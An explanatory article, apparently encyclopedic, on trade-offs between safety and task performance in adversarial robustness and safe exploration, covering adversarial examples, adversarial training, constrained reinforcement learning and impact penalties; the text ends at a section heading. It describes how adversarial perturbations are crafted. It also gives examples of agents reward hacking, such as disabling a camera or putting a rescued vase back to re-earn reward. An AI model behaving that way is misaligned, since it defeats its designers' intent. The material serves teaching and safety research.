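# Trade-offs between safety and task performance in adversarial robustness and safe exploration

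## Accidents in machine learning and the two problems studied here

Adversarial robustness and safe exploration are two research problems in AI safety. Both concern machine learning systems, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data or experience instead of following rules written by a programmer. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep giving correct answers when somebody has tampered with its input to cause an error. Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without doing serious harm. Researchers have studied both problems for more than a decade and have found that methods for reducing harm tend to make a system worse at its task or slower to learn it. An image classifier that resists tampering often labels ordinary photographs less accurately, and a robot that avoids every risky movement may need longer to learn its job. Working out where this trade-off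 comes from, how large it is and when it disappears takes both mathematics and measurement.

### Classifiers, policies and rewards

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) writes an image classifier as f: ℝᵐ → {1, …, k}, which maps m pixel values to one of k labels, such as "panda". Engineers fit the function to a training set of labelled examples and then score it on a test set that they held back. They traditionally assume that all these examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Under that assumption, according to Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), machine learning began to match people on several benchmarks around 2013. An attacker breaks the assumption by choosing unusual inputs and by sending one successful input repeatedly.

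Other systems, such as reinforcement learning agents, take actions. At each step, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the step. The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. A cleaning robot might earn one point for every mess it removes, and its policy might be to drive to the nearest visible mess and mop. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward. This requires exploration, which means trying actions that do not currently look best in order to learn their effects. For example, the robot might try a new mopping stroke even though the old one works. Some common methods explore by choosing actions at random part of the time.

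Task performance is how well a system does its intended job, measured by accuracy for a classifier and total reward for an agent. These measures usually leave out harm the system causes while doing the job.

### The cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. It sorts accidents by where in the design process things go wrong, and illustrates them with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

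Sometimes the objective is wrong. The objective is the formula used to score the system during training, such as the share of words a speech recogniser gets right or a Go program's chance of winning. Suppose a designer rewards the robot only for moving a box across a room, and the shortest route goes through a vase. The highest-scoring policy knocks the vase over because the objective leaves it out. The paper calls this a negative side effect. A wrong objective can also lead to reward hacking. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no messes can earn the full reward by disabling its own camera.

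An objective can also be correct but take too much work to check often. The robot, for example, should throw out stray candy wrappers but put stray phones aside. Asking everyone in the office about every object would settle each case but make the robot useless. It therefore has to extrapolate from a few answers, and may do so badly. Amodei and colleagues call the problem of preventing such mistakes scalable oversight.

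The remaining category is harm from the learning process itself, where the objective is correct but the system has too little data, poorly chosen data or too crude a model. One problem in this category is safe exploration. The robot should experiment with mopping strategies, for example, but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The paper also includes robustness to distributional shift, which is a problem when a system trains on data from one distribution, p₀, and is then used on data from another, p*. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does very badly on noisy ones, and is often highly confident in its wrong transcriptions. A robot trained to clean factory floors may use the same harsh chemicals in an office.

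The categories overlap. One could blame the mop in the outlet on an objective with no penalty for short circuits. It is also an exploration problem because, even with a perfect penalty, the robot would not learn to avoid short circuits until it had caused one, unless it had some other way of knowing.

### Why the authors left superintelligence aside

In 2016, much of the public discussion of AI accidents was about what would happen if someone gave a badly specified goal to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Amodei and colleagues thought that such scenarios invited imprecise speculation and were not needed to discuss accidents productively. They preferred to discuss practical, though often very general, issues with the techniques of the day, and expected these issues to matter more as systems became more capable and autonomous.

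Amodei gave a more tactical reason in an interview that Conn (2016) published in *Transcript*. He said research progresses through "the empirical feedback loop", in which someone suspects that a system has a problem, tests it, finds that it has one part of the problem but not another, and tries again. Nobody can do this with a system that does not exist. Amodei also said that researchers who had dismissed long-term worries as too vague to work on liked having something to work on, while people who worried about the long term could recognise their scenarios as the same problems in a much stronger system. He was describing the reception of his own paper two months after it appeared, so his account calls for slight caution.

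"Near-term" problems here are those that researchers can test in existing systems. The term leaves open how serious the harm could become and whether the findings apply to more capable AI, which is a separate dispute.

### Adversarial examples

The 2016 paper discusses adversarial examples under reward hacking rather than as one of its five named problems. If a neural network is used to evaluate whether a robot has met an abstract goal, it may be badly wrong on some inputs, and a reward-seeking agent could end up exploiting them. The paper mentions attacks by outsiders only under security, in a list of related topics. Leaving adversarial examples off the main list makes some sense, since an attack has a culprit and an accident normally doesn't, but the attacker exploits a weakness that is already there. Eight months later, OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017)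 presented them as a concrete safety problem that could be worked on in the short term, because they show that simple, modern algorithms already behave in unintended ways.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term, took an image x that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r such that f(x + r) = l, with all pixel values still between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they used an approximate search. For every network and image they tried, they found an altered copy that was hard to tell from the original but that the network misclassified, including one set of photographs that were all labelled "ostrich".

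The direction of the change explains this, not its size. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still labelled 51% correctly. It labelled none correctly after far fainter adversarial changes made for that specific network.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much cheaper way to get the direction. Let J be the cost that training tries to reduce, which is high when the model is wrong. For each pixel, compute whether making it brighter or darker would raise J, then move every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

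η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

The altered image is x + η. With ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest difference an ordinary digital image can record, the attack changed a network's classification of a photograph from panda to gibbon. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n inputs and the weights have average size m, the attack shifts the total by εmn. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the shift in the total grows with the number of pixels, which is large.

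The number ε is the perturbation limit, the largest change that the attacker is assumed to be able to make. Two scores follow from it:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly, so that f(x) = y, where y is the true label.
- Robust accuracy is the share still classified correctly under a specified attack, so that f(x + η) = y for the change η that the attack finds within the limit.

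In one early experiment, a simple classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s had an accuracy of 98.4% on clean digits (its clean accuracy) and 1% on digits attacked with ε = 0.25 (its robust accuracy). People can still read digits altered that much.

Robust accuracy is always measured against a particular attack at a particular ε. A stronger attack might find errors that the first one missed, so the published figure is normally an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the worst possible change within ε.

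There is some disagreement about what counts as an adversarial example. Goodfellow, who helped write the 2013 paper, later argued for a broader definition that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, even if the change is large or the attack fails. A photograph of an apple in a mesh bag qualifies if someone went looking for a picture that would confuse the model. On this view, the ε limit is a convenience for researchers, because a slightly altered panda is still a panda and can be scored automatically without anyone relabeling it. Real attackers need not respect such a limit and can, for example, put stickers on a stop sign. The narrower definition is still in use, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines the term by a small, well-crafted change to a natural input. Nearly everything researchers can measure precisely about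 how much task performance is lost to robustness concerns this narrower definition.

Which of the two accuracies should a buyer care about? That depends on how often attacks happen. If a share p of all inputs comes from an attacker and every error costs the same, the accuracy to expect is

(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × robust accuracy.

Goodfellow worked this out for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A defence called ALP raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy, so it was worth using only if p, the share of inputs supplied by attackers, was at least about 7.1%. A second defence, M-PGD, had better clean accuracy than ALP, but at no p did it beat both ALP and the undefended model. The best available combinations form a trade-off curve, along which more of one accuracy means less of the other, and some defences are not worth using at any attack rate. The 7.1% threshold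 is uncertain, because a stronger attack on ALP would raise it, and attackers may well seek out the weaker model, in which case p would differ between the two models.

### Where later schemes put the two problems

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, turned a list of safety problems into small games. The agent moves one cell at a time on a grid no larger than ten by ten, typically gaining 50 points for reaching a goal and losing one point per step. Each game has two scores. The agent receives the reward R, but it never sees the performance function R*, which measures what the designers want, including safety. An agent that stands still does no harm in these worlds, but it can score lower on R* than one that reaches the goal unsafely.

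Leike and colleagues call a problem one of specification when R and R* differ, as in side effects and reward hacking. They call it one of robustness when the two are identical, so the reward is correct but something else makes it hard to earn. Robustness problems include safe exploration, robustness to adversaries, and distributional shift. Their test for adversaries uses a game rather than doctored photographs. The agent chooses between two boxes while an opponent predicts its choice and hides the reward in the other one.

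*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides the field again, this time into four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and the safety of a system's surroundings. Adversarial robustness now has its own heading, under robustness, but safe exploration no longer has one. Work on safe exploration is cited under alignment, among the references on unintended consequences. The paper also repeats a point that the 2016 paper made in passing, that if a neural network supplies the objective, any system that maximises the objective has an incentive to find the network's errors, much as an attacker does.

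Classification schemes group the two problems differently, but the differences matter little. A more useful similarity is that researchers have studied both extensively. Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems, and Hendrycks and colleagues rated adversarial robustness among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences.

### What counts as safe exploration

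Safe exploration is exploring without causing serious or irreversible harm while learning. Safe behavior at the end of training is not enough, because a robot that has stopped falling down the stairs by then may have fallen down them many times before.

The standard example is a robot helicopter that learns to fly. A crash may break it and end its learning. A fixed override is often enough to prevent this, such as spinning the propellers to gain height whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues point out that this works only when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. Nobody could list every possible failure for a system that runs a power grid. Yet even a little prior knowledge can make exploration much safer. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs no expertise to know that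 the book is safer.

Some formal definitions of safe exploration require that the agent can return to a safe state with high probability, others that its reward never drops below a minimum, and others that a separate safety measure stays within a limit. The definitions also differ in strictness. Amodei and colleagues ask that the harm from exploring not outweigh its long-term value, which permits some harm if the benefit is large enough, whereas a hard limit applies however large the benefit.

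In a test by Leike and colleagues, a robot that is not waterproof has to cross an island to reach a goal. At every step it receives its distance to the nearest water, and a hard limit requires that distance to stay above zero from the start of training. The researchers trained two algorithms that were standard at the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning because neither had a mechanism for using the distance reading.

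This result fits poorly with Leike and colleagues' suggestion, in the same paper, that robustness problems deserve lower priority than specification problems because they are self-correcting. They reason that a more robust agent earns more reward, so it has an incentive to improve. On the island, this holds for the finished policy, but the correction came only after a hundred robots were ruined, and the final score does not count those losses.

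## Why a safety requirement lowers the best achievable task score

A rule that forbids some behaviour cannot raise the best score available to a system. Let Π be the set of all policies an agent could follow, let J(π) be the average task score of policy π, and let Π_safe be the policies in Π that meet a safety requirement. Then

max J(π) over Π_safe ≤ max J(π) over Π

The best safe policy also belongs to Π, so the best policy in Π scores at least as high. The safety requirement lowers the best achievable score by the difference between these two scores, which is zero if at least one top-scoring policy is safe and positive otherwise. The same reasoning applies to classifiers if J is clean accuracy and Π_safe is the set of classifiers whose robust accuracy reaches a required level.

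The inequality does not specify how much a safety requirement lowers the best achievable task score. It also applies to the best policy that exists, which may be much better than the one training finds.

### Putting a price on harm

A safety requirement often takes the form of a limit. If C(π) is the average harm that a policy causes, the agent has to maximise J(π) while keeping C(π) ≤ d, where d is the most harm the designer will accept. This is a constrained decision process, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, proposed as the main formalism for safe exploration. Alternatively, the designer can subtract harm from the score, so that the agent maximises

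J(π) − λ · C(π)

The penalty weight λ is zero or more, and sets how many points the agent loses for each unit of harm.

Suppose a robot scores 20 points for crossing a room, minus one for each step. The direct route takes 10 steps but breaks a vase, and the route around it takes 14. A robot that stands still scores nothing.

| Behaviour | Task score | Vases broken | Task score minus 8 per vase |
|---|---|---|---|
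| Direct route | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Way round | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of λ per broken vase, the direct route is worth 10 − λ and the way round is worth 6, so the two are equal at λ = 4. The robot breaks the vase if λ is below 4 and goes round if λ is above 4, which lowers its task score from 10 to 6. Raising λ from 5 to 500 changes nothing, because the robot already breaks no vases.

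Suppose the robot chooses its route at random, taking the direct one with probability p. It then scores 6 + 4p and breaks p vases per trip on average. Under a limit of d vases per trip, with d between 0 and 1, the best average score is 6 + 4d. Loosening the limit by a tenth of a vase raises that score by 0.4 points, a rate of 4 points per vase. Mathematicians call this rate the Lagrange multiplier of the limit. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that it is the λ at which the problem with a penalty and the problem with a limit have the same solution.

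The multiplier on a safety limit is zero when the limit rules out nothing the agent would otherwise do. If a second route round the vase also took 10 steps, the robot could still score 10 without breaking anything. The multiplier is infinite when no policy can meet the limit. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), on motion planning for self-driving cars, assigns such a multiplier to each state the car can be in. Zero means the state is safe, a finite value means the car is at the edge of safety, and an infinite value means it can no longer satisfy the constraint.

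The right λ is hard to guess in advance. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robots in a learned simulation, adjusts λ during training because the balance between reward and harm would depend too much on a fixed value chosen by hand. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which λ rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls once the agent is back within it.

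Tuning λ by hand can also fail if a designer starts with a high λ and lowers it until the robot does something useful. If the way round took 25 steps, and so scored −5, the robot would stand still at any λ above 10 and break the vase at any λ below 10. No λ would make it take the way round. Lindner and colleagues warn that even when a good setting exists, tuning in fixed steps can skip it and go straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

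### What the task score leaves out

Going round the vase lowers the robot's task score from 10 to 6. Suppose the vase is worth 8 points to its owner. The direct route, which breaks the vase, then has a total value of 10 − 8 = 2, while the way round is still worth 6. The safer robot does 4 points worse on the task score, which measures only crossing time, but the household is 4 points better off overall.

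This depends on the vase's value. If the vase were worth only 1 point, the direct route would be better overall (9 against 6), and a strict ban on breakages would lose 3 points. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar point with an omelette. An agent cannot make one without breaking eggs, so a rule against irreversible changes forbids the omelette however large the reward. With a suitable penalty, the agent would still break the eggs but would no longer break a vase to save a few steps. Penalties also suit harms that come in degrees, such as extra wear on a robot's arm. But a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty, which is a good reason to use a hard limit where no reward would justify the harm.

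### Why penalising all change costs too much

A robot could break a vase, scratch the floor or short out a socket, and nobody can list everything it should leave alone. Researchers have therefore tried impact penalties, which subtract points for changing the surroundings in general. But a crude measure of change also penalises harmless and useful changes.

Suppose the robot has to push three chairs aside to get around the vase, and the penalty is λ for each object disturbed. The direct route scores 10 − λ and the detour scores 6 − 3λ, so the direct route is better at every λ. Above λ = 10, the robot stands still. No value of λ makes it take the detour, so the only way to save the vase with this penalty is to give up all 10 points, even though the detour would give up only 4.

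Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and loses reward in proportion to the mass of waste it releases, with a weight λ setting the size of the penalty. Some reactions produce harmless oxygen, while others produce less waste but most of it is toxic. The penalty favours the toxic reactions because they release less mass. A high λ makes the system shut the plant down, while a low λ risks releasing poison. Tuning λ can't fix this because the penalty measures the mass of the waste instead of its toxicity.

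The designer must also choose what to compare the present state with. Amodei and colleagues noted that an agent penalised for any difference from the starting state has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer. The agent only had to reach a goal square, and could do so just as quickly without touching the food. With no penalty, it usually left the sushi alone. Under two of the three penalties that compared the present state with the starting state, it took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it.

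Comparing the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing fixes this but creates a new problem. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a change. Under some penalties, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removed this incentive.

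The measure must also distinguish small harms from large ones. A penalty that depends only on whether the agent can restore the original state is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues used relative reachability, which measures how much harder the agent has made it to reach each possible state, averaged over all states. In a game where the agent had to move a box, the simpler penalty was at its maximum whichever way the box went, so the agent took the shortest route and got the box stuck in a corner. With relative reachability, the agent took a slightly longer route that left the box movable.

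*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures side effects using goals instead of states. Its method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random. Before each action, the method compares how well the agent could pursue each extra goal after acting with how well it could after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences, divided by a scaling term and multiplied by λ. Breaking equipment incurs a large penalty because it changes the agent's prospects for many goals. In one small test world, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

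Even this measure can penalise completing the task. In these games, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any of its extra goals. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore λ, which left a reward of 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

### Moving along the curve and moving towards it

When all possible policies are plotted by task score and safety, the trade-off curve is the outer edge of the points. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the policies on this curve Pareto optimal, which is the standard term. If a system is on the curve, its designer can change λ or d to give up task score for more safety, or the reverse. A system inside the curve can improve on both, and most trained systems are probably inside it because training rarely finds the best policy.

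This explains a result that seems to contradict the inequality at the start. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a game in which an agent creates or removes patterns of living cells on a grid. The cells grow and die by simple rules, so a careless move can destroy fragile green patterns unrelated to the task. Agents trained on reward alone did the task well but caused large side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) compares agents trained with attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks with agents trained using PPO, a standard algorithm, without a penalty.

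On the task with the most unpredictable surroundings, the penalised agent earned 111% of PPO's reward with 39% of its side effects. It also beat PPO on both measures in an easier task. On a third task it matched PPO's reward with about a quarter fewer side effects, and on the fourth it earned less reward but had 63% of PPO's side effects. Turner and colleagues write that safety may necessarily reduce reward for optimal policies, "but not necessarily for learned policies". They suspect, but did not establish, that the penalty also sped up learning by acting as a hint. A policy with PPO's reward and fewer side effects must have been possible, but PPO had not learned one after five million training steps.

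An agent penalised for differences from the starting grid earned less reward than the attainable-utility agent on all four tasks, and usually earned none on the unpredictable one. However, it caused fewer side effects on two of the calmer tasks, where little changed unless the agent changed it. The attainable-utility penalty needed a moderate weight, λ, because the agent stopped moving when λ was too high.

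Later experiments try to separate the two kinds of movement. *SHAPO* (2026) reports that the starting value of the multiplier affects the balance between reward and harm in one common algorithm, and that a modified training method gave a better set of combinations at every starting value tested. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) ran a standard algorithm on a simulated racing task with harm limits of 15, 25 and 35 to trace its trade-off curve, but the algorithm exceeded tighter limits by more. A method that used a vision-language model to anticipate collisions stayed within its limit and still earned a high reward, a result the standard algorithm could not have matched with a stricter limit.

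The trade-off curves in such studies connect the best results among the methods tested. In *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of industrial planning problems, the algorithm TRPOLag reached this curve more often than the other algorithms. Nobody knows how far such curves are from the best achievable results, so a measured trade-off may partly reflect poor training.

### Does every safe agent have a more effective unsafe counterpart?

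One could make a stronger claim than the inequality, that for almost any goal and almost any agent that achieves it safely, some other agent achieves more of it unsafely. This is nearly trivial for a mediocre safe agent, which another safe agent can usually outperform too. For the best safe agent, the claim holds only if every top-scoring policy is unsafe. It fails if a safe agent can reach the maximum score, as in fetching one cup of coffee with no bonus for speed, or if unsafe behaviour ruins the task, as when a delivery robot crashes.

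A safety requirement is more likely to lower the best achievable score when there are many possible behaviours and safety has little to do with the score. Suppose an agent has a million possible behaviours, of which 1% are safe, and each has a random score between 0 and 100. There is a 99% chance that the best behaviour is unsafe, but the best of the 10,000 safe behaviours will score about 99.99 on average, only about 0.01 points below the best overall. The expected gap could be huge if a few behaviours scored far higher than the rest. So even when a safety requirement almost always lowers the best score, the reduction can be tiny or very large.

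An unsafe agent can still be harmful when the gap is small. Amodei and colleagues observed that an agent may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage if its objective leaves the disruption out. If the path around the vase took 11 steps, taking it would lower the score by only one point, but a robot with no penalty for breaking the vase would still break it every time. A small gap does mean that the harm can be prevented with little loss of performance, which matters when developers compete and may be reluctant to give up much.

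### If the reward already counts the harm

Arguably, none of this needs a separate theory of safety. If the reward includes every harm at its true value, the robot loses 8 points for breaking the vase, so it goes around it without any further rule. The same argument applies to learning. An agent's regret is the reward it loses over its whole life, including training, compared with always following the best policy. If one catastrophe would outweigh everything else combined, an agent can keep its regret low only by avoiding the catastrophe while it gathers information. On this view, safe exploration is ordinary learning with some very large negative rewards.

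This is a sound account of what a designer should want, and it also helps explain why a lower task score can be an overall gain. It is less useful as a method, because someone must first identify the harms and decide how heavily to penalise each one. Wainwright and Eckersley note that they could easily have taught their agents to spare the green patterns by penalising damage to them, but that side effects in general are too numerous to list. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how far the stated reward might be wrong, so a designer who was certain of having accounted for everything could set it to zero.

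Correct penalties for harm are not enough if the agent does not know them in advance. For example, a cleaning robot may not know that putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet is dangerous. In such cases, low regret cannot be guaranteed without prior knowledge, which could come from a simulator, a demonstration or a person who can give a warning.

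## Why resisting adversarial examples can cost accuracy

The designer of a classifier knows at least one harm in advance, a wrong label on an input that an attacker has changed by no more than the perturbation limit ε. Adversarial training penalises these errors in the training objective. It works better than most other defences, but it usually lowers accuracy on unmodified inputs. Some researchers argue that this drop is unavoidable, while others attribute it to too little data, too simple a model or a poor training method.

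### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ, the numbers that determine its answers, to make its average cost small. Let L(x, y; θ) be the cost of the network's answer to image x with true label y. Ordinary training then looks for

min over θ of E[ L(x, y; θ) ]

where E is the average over the training data. Adversarial training swaps each image for the most damaging altered version of it:

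min over θ of E[ max over η of L(x + η, y; θ) ]

Here η can be any change within the limit ε, and the label y stays the same.

In practice, the computer alternates between the two halves of this problem. It first holds the network fixed and searches for an η that raises the loss on each image. The usual search takes several small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss, and limits each pixel's total change to ε. (The attack by Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size ε.) The computer then holds the altered images fixed, adjusts θ to lower the loss on them, and starts again with the next batch. The repeated searches typically slow training more than tenfold, according to Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*.

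Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that adversarial training can improve accuracy on unaltered images when training images are scarce, especially with handwritten digits. The altered copies may teach the network to ignore changes that don't matter, much as rotated or cropped copies do. As they added more training images, however, the adversarially trained networks became less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks.

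### Evidence that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras and colleagues explain the loss with an artificial classification problem. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of feature:

- One reliable feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features is a random number from a bell curve with mean μy and standard deviation 1, where μ is small.

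Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and μ is 0.04. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51.6% of the time. Averaging the features cancels most of the random variation. The average has a mean of 0.04 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is wrong about 3 times in 100,000. A classifier that uses this average is almost perfect and doesn't need the reliable feature.

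Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 0.08, which is 2μ. The attacker shifts each weak feature by 0.08 towards the wrong label, so their average is centred on −0.04 instead of 0.04 and the classifier is almost always wrong. The reliable feature is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.08 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature has clean and robust accuracy of 95%.

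Could a cleverer classifier do well on both? Tsipras and colleagues prove that none can. If a classifier's clean error rate is e and ε is at least 2μ, then

robust accuracy ≤ e · p / (1 − p)

With p = 95%, the right-hand side is 19e, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy (e = 1%) has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
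| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 100% | 0% |

A short counting argument gives the 19%. After the attack, an input with label +1 has weak features exactly like those of an input with label −1, while its reliable feature still reads +1 in 95% of cases. Unaltered inputs with label −1 show the same combination 5% of the time, when the reliable feature happens to be wrong. The classifier can't tell these two groups apart. If it answers +1, it is right about the attacked inputs and wrong about the unaltered ones. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can afford to be wrong on 1% of unaltered inputs, which is a fifth of that 5%. It can therefore answer +1 to at most a fifth of these ambiguous inputs, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. (In the remaining 5% of attacked inputs both kinds of feature point the wrong way, and getting those right would use up the permitted errors much faster.)

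This trade-off is unavoidable because the theorem covers every classifier, however large, even with unlimited training data. Moving from 95% to 99% clean accuracy lowers robust accuracy by 76 points, which is worthwhile only if attackers supply less than 5% of the inputs. For a standard type of linear classifier, Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training yields more than 99% clean and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training yields 95% on both.

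In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found that photographs contain something similar to one reliable feature and 10,000 weak ones. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as how furry the animal looks. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, and robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image. This section calls useful features fragile if they are not robustly useful. Ordinary training does nothing to discourage fragile features, since it rewards anything that predicts the label.

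Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile features help a network classify ordinary images. They built a training set whose labels look wrong, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For example, they would alter a photograph of a dog imperceptibly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". A second network trained only on these altered pictures was right on 63.3% of normal, correctly labelled test photographs. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%.

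In that version the researchers chose each wrong label at random, and a small amount of the visible content may still have helped. They then ran a stricter version in which they gave all images of a given class the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible dogs and cats would then get normal photographs wrong. The second network still scored 43.7% on them. It must have learned from the imperceptible changes, so those changes contain patterns that also occur in real photographs and help to classify them.

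The experiment shows that fragile features carry real information, but a classifier may not need them, because the robust features might contain the same information. Ilyas and colleagues point out that in problems very similar to their own theoretical example, a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate and fragile one. In such a case, adversarial training could remove the fragile features without reducing accuracy.

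### Errors near the boundary

Zhang and colleagues divide a classifier's mistakes in a way that makes the trade-off adjustable. Its natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that it gets wrong, or 1 minus its clean accuracy. Its boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes. An attacker can push these inputs across. Every successful attack falls into one of the two groups, so

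robust error = natural error + boundary error

If a classifier mislabels 10 photographs out of 100, and an attacker can push another 40 across the boundary, its robust error is 50%.

Reducing a classifier's error under attack (robust error) can increase its error on unaltered inputs (natural error). Zhang and colleagues give an example in which inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into stripes of width ε whose correct labels alternate between negative and positive. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but an attacker can move any point into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50%, but an attacker cannot change its answers, so its robust error is also 50%, the lowest possible.

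The loss is unavoidable in this example too, but the example is unusual because the attacker moves a point to where the correct label is different. An accurate classifier rightly changes its answer there. Robust accuracy counts that change as an error and gives a higher score to a classifier that keeps the original label. This is a good reason to choose ε small enough that an attack can't change the correct label.

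Zhang and colleagues turned the division into a training method called TRADES. It minimises the average of

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over η of L(f(x), f(x + η))

The first term penalises wrong answers on unaltered images. The second penalises any difference between the network's answer to an image and its answer to the most damaging altered copy, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The second term is weighted by 1/λ, so a smaller λ means more robustness. When Zhang and colleagues raised 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, natural error rose from 8.7% to 18.3% and boundary error fell from 64.8% to 31.1%. On handwritten digits, the same change raised natural error by only a quarter of a percentage point.

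Both errors in the equation would be zero if a classifier labelled every image correctly and kept its boundary more than ε away from all of them, so the equation alone doesn't imply a trade-off. Whether such a classifier is possible depends on how far apart the classes are.

### Do image classes leave enough room?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest distance between two training images with different labels in each of four image datasets. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value. If an attacker can change each pixel value by up to ε, a robust and accurate classifier needs this smallest distance to be more than 2ε. Otherwise, the attacker could reach the midpoint between the two images from either one.

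| Images | Usual ε | Smallest distance between classes | Distance divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

All four pass if we exclude a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. Test images are also far from training images of other classes.

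Yang and colleagues then prove that separation between classes is enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. If every possible image of one class is at least 2r from every possible image of any other class, a classifier can label each input with the nearest class. An attacker who changes a cat image by less than r leaves it less than r from the cat class and more than r from every other class, so the label stays "cat". This classifier has 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy against attacks smaller than r. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They reply that the artificial distribution used by Tsipras and colleagues has overlapping classes, and that the theorem assumes an attack at least as large as the distance between the class averages. Real attacks, they argue, are small compared with the separation between real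 classes.

The theorem is right, but the measurements support it less well than they seem to. Yang and colleagues measured samples, as they acknowledge, and samples with many dimensions are nearly always far apart. In the Tsipras distribution, which has 10,000 weak features, two inputs with opposite labels will practically always differ by more than 3 on at least one of these features, over 35 times the attacker's limit of 0.08. Measured in the same way as the photographs, these classes would look extremely well separated, yet no classifier can have both 99% clean accuracy and more than 19% robust accuracy on them. The attack only has to make an input look typical of the other class, which it can do without bringing the input close to any particular example of that class.

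So the distances show that some function labels all the images in these four collections correctly, with enough margin to withstand attacks, but they don't show whether any function can do the same for all the images the collections were drawn from.

Human vision appears to be both accurate and robust, since a change too small to see doesn't alter what a person sees. However, Tsipras and colleagues argue that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. Human vision is therefore good evidence that a robust classifier can be quite accurate, but weaker evidence that it can match the most accurate non-robust one.

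### How far a robust boundary has to move

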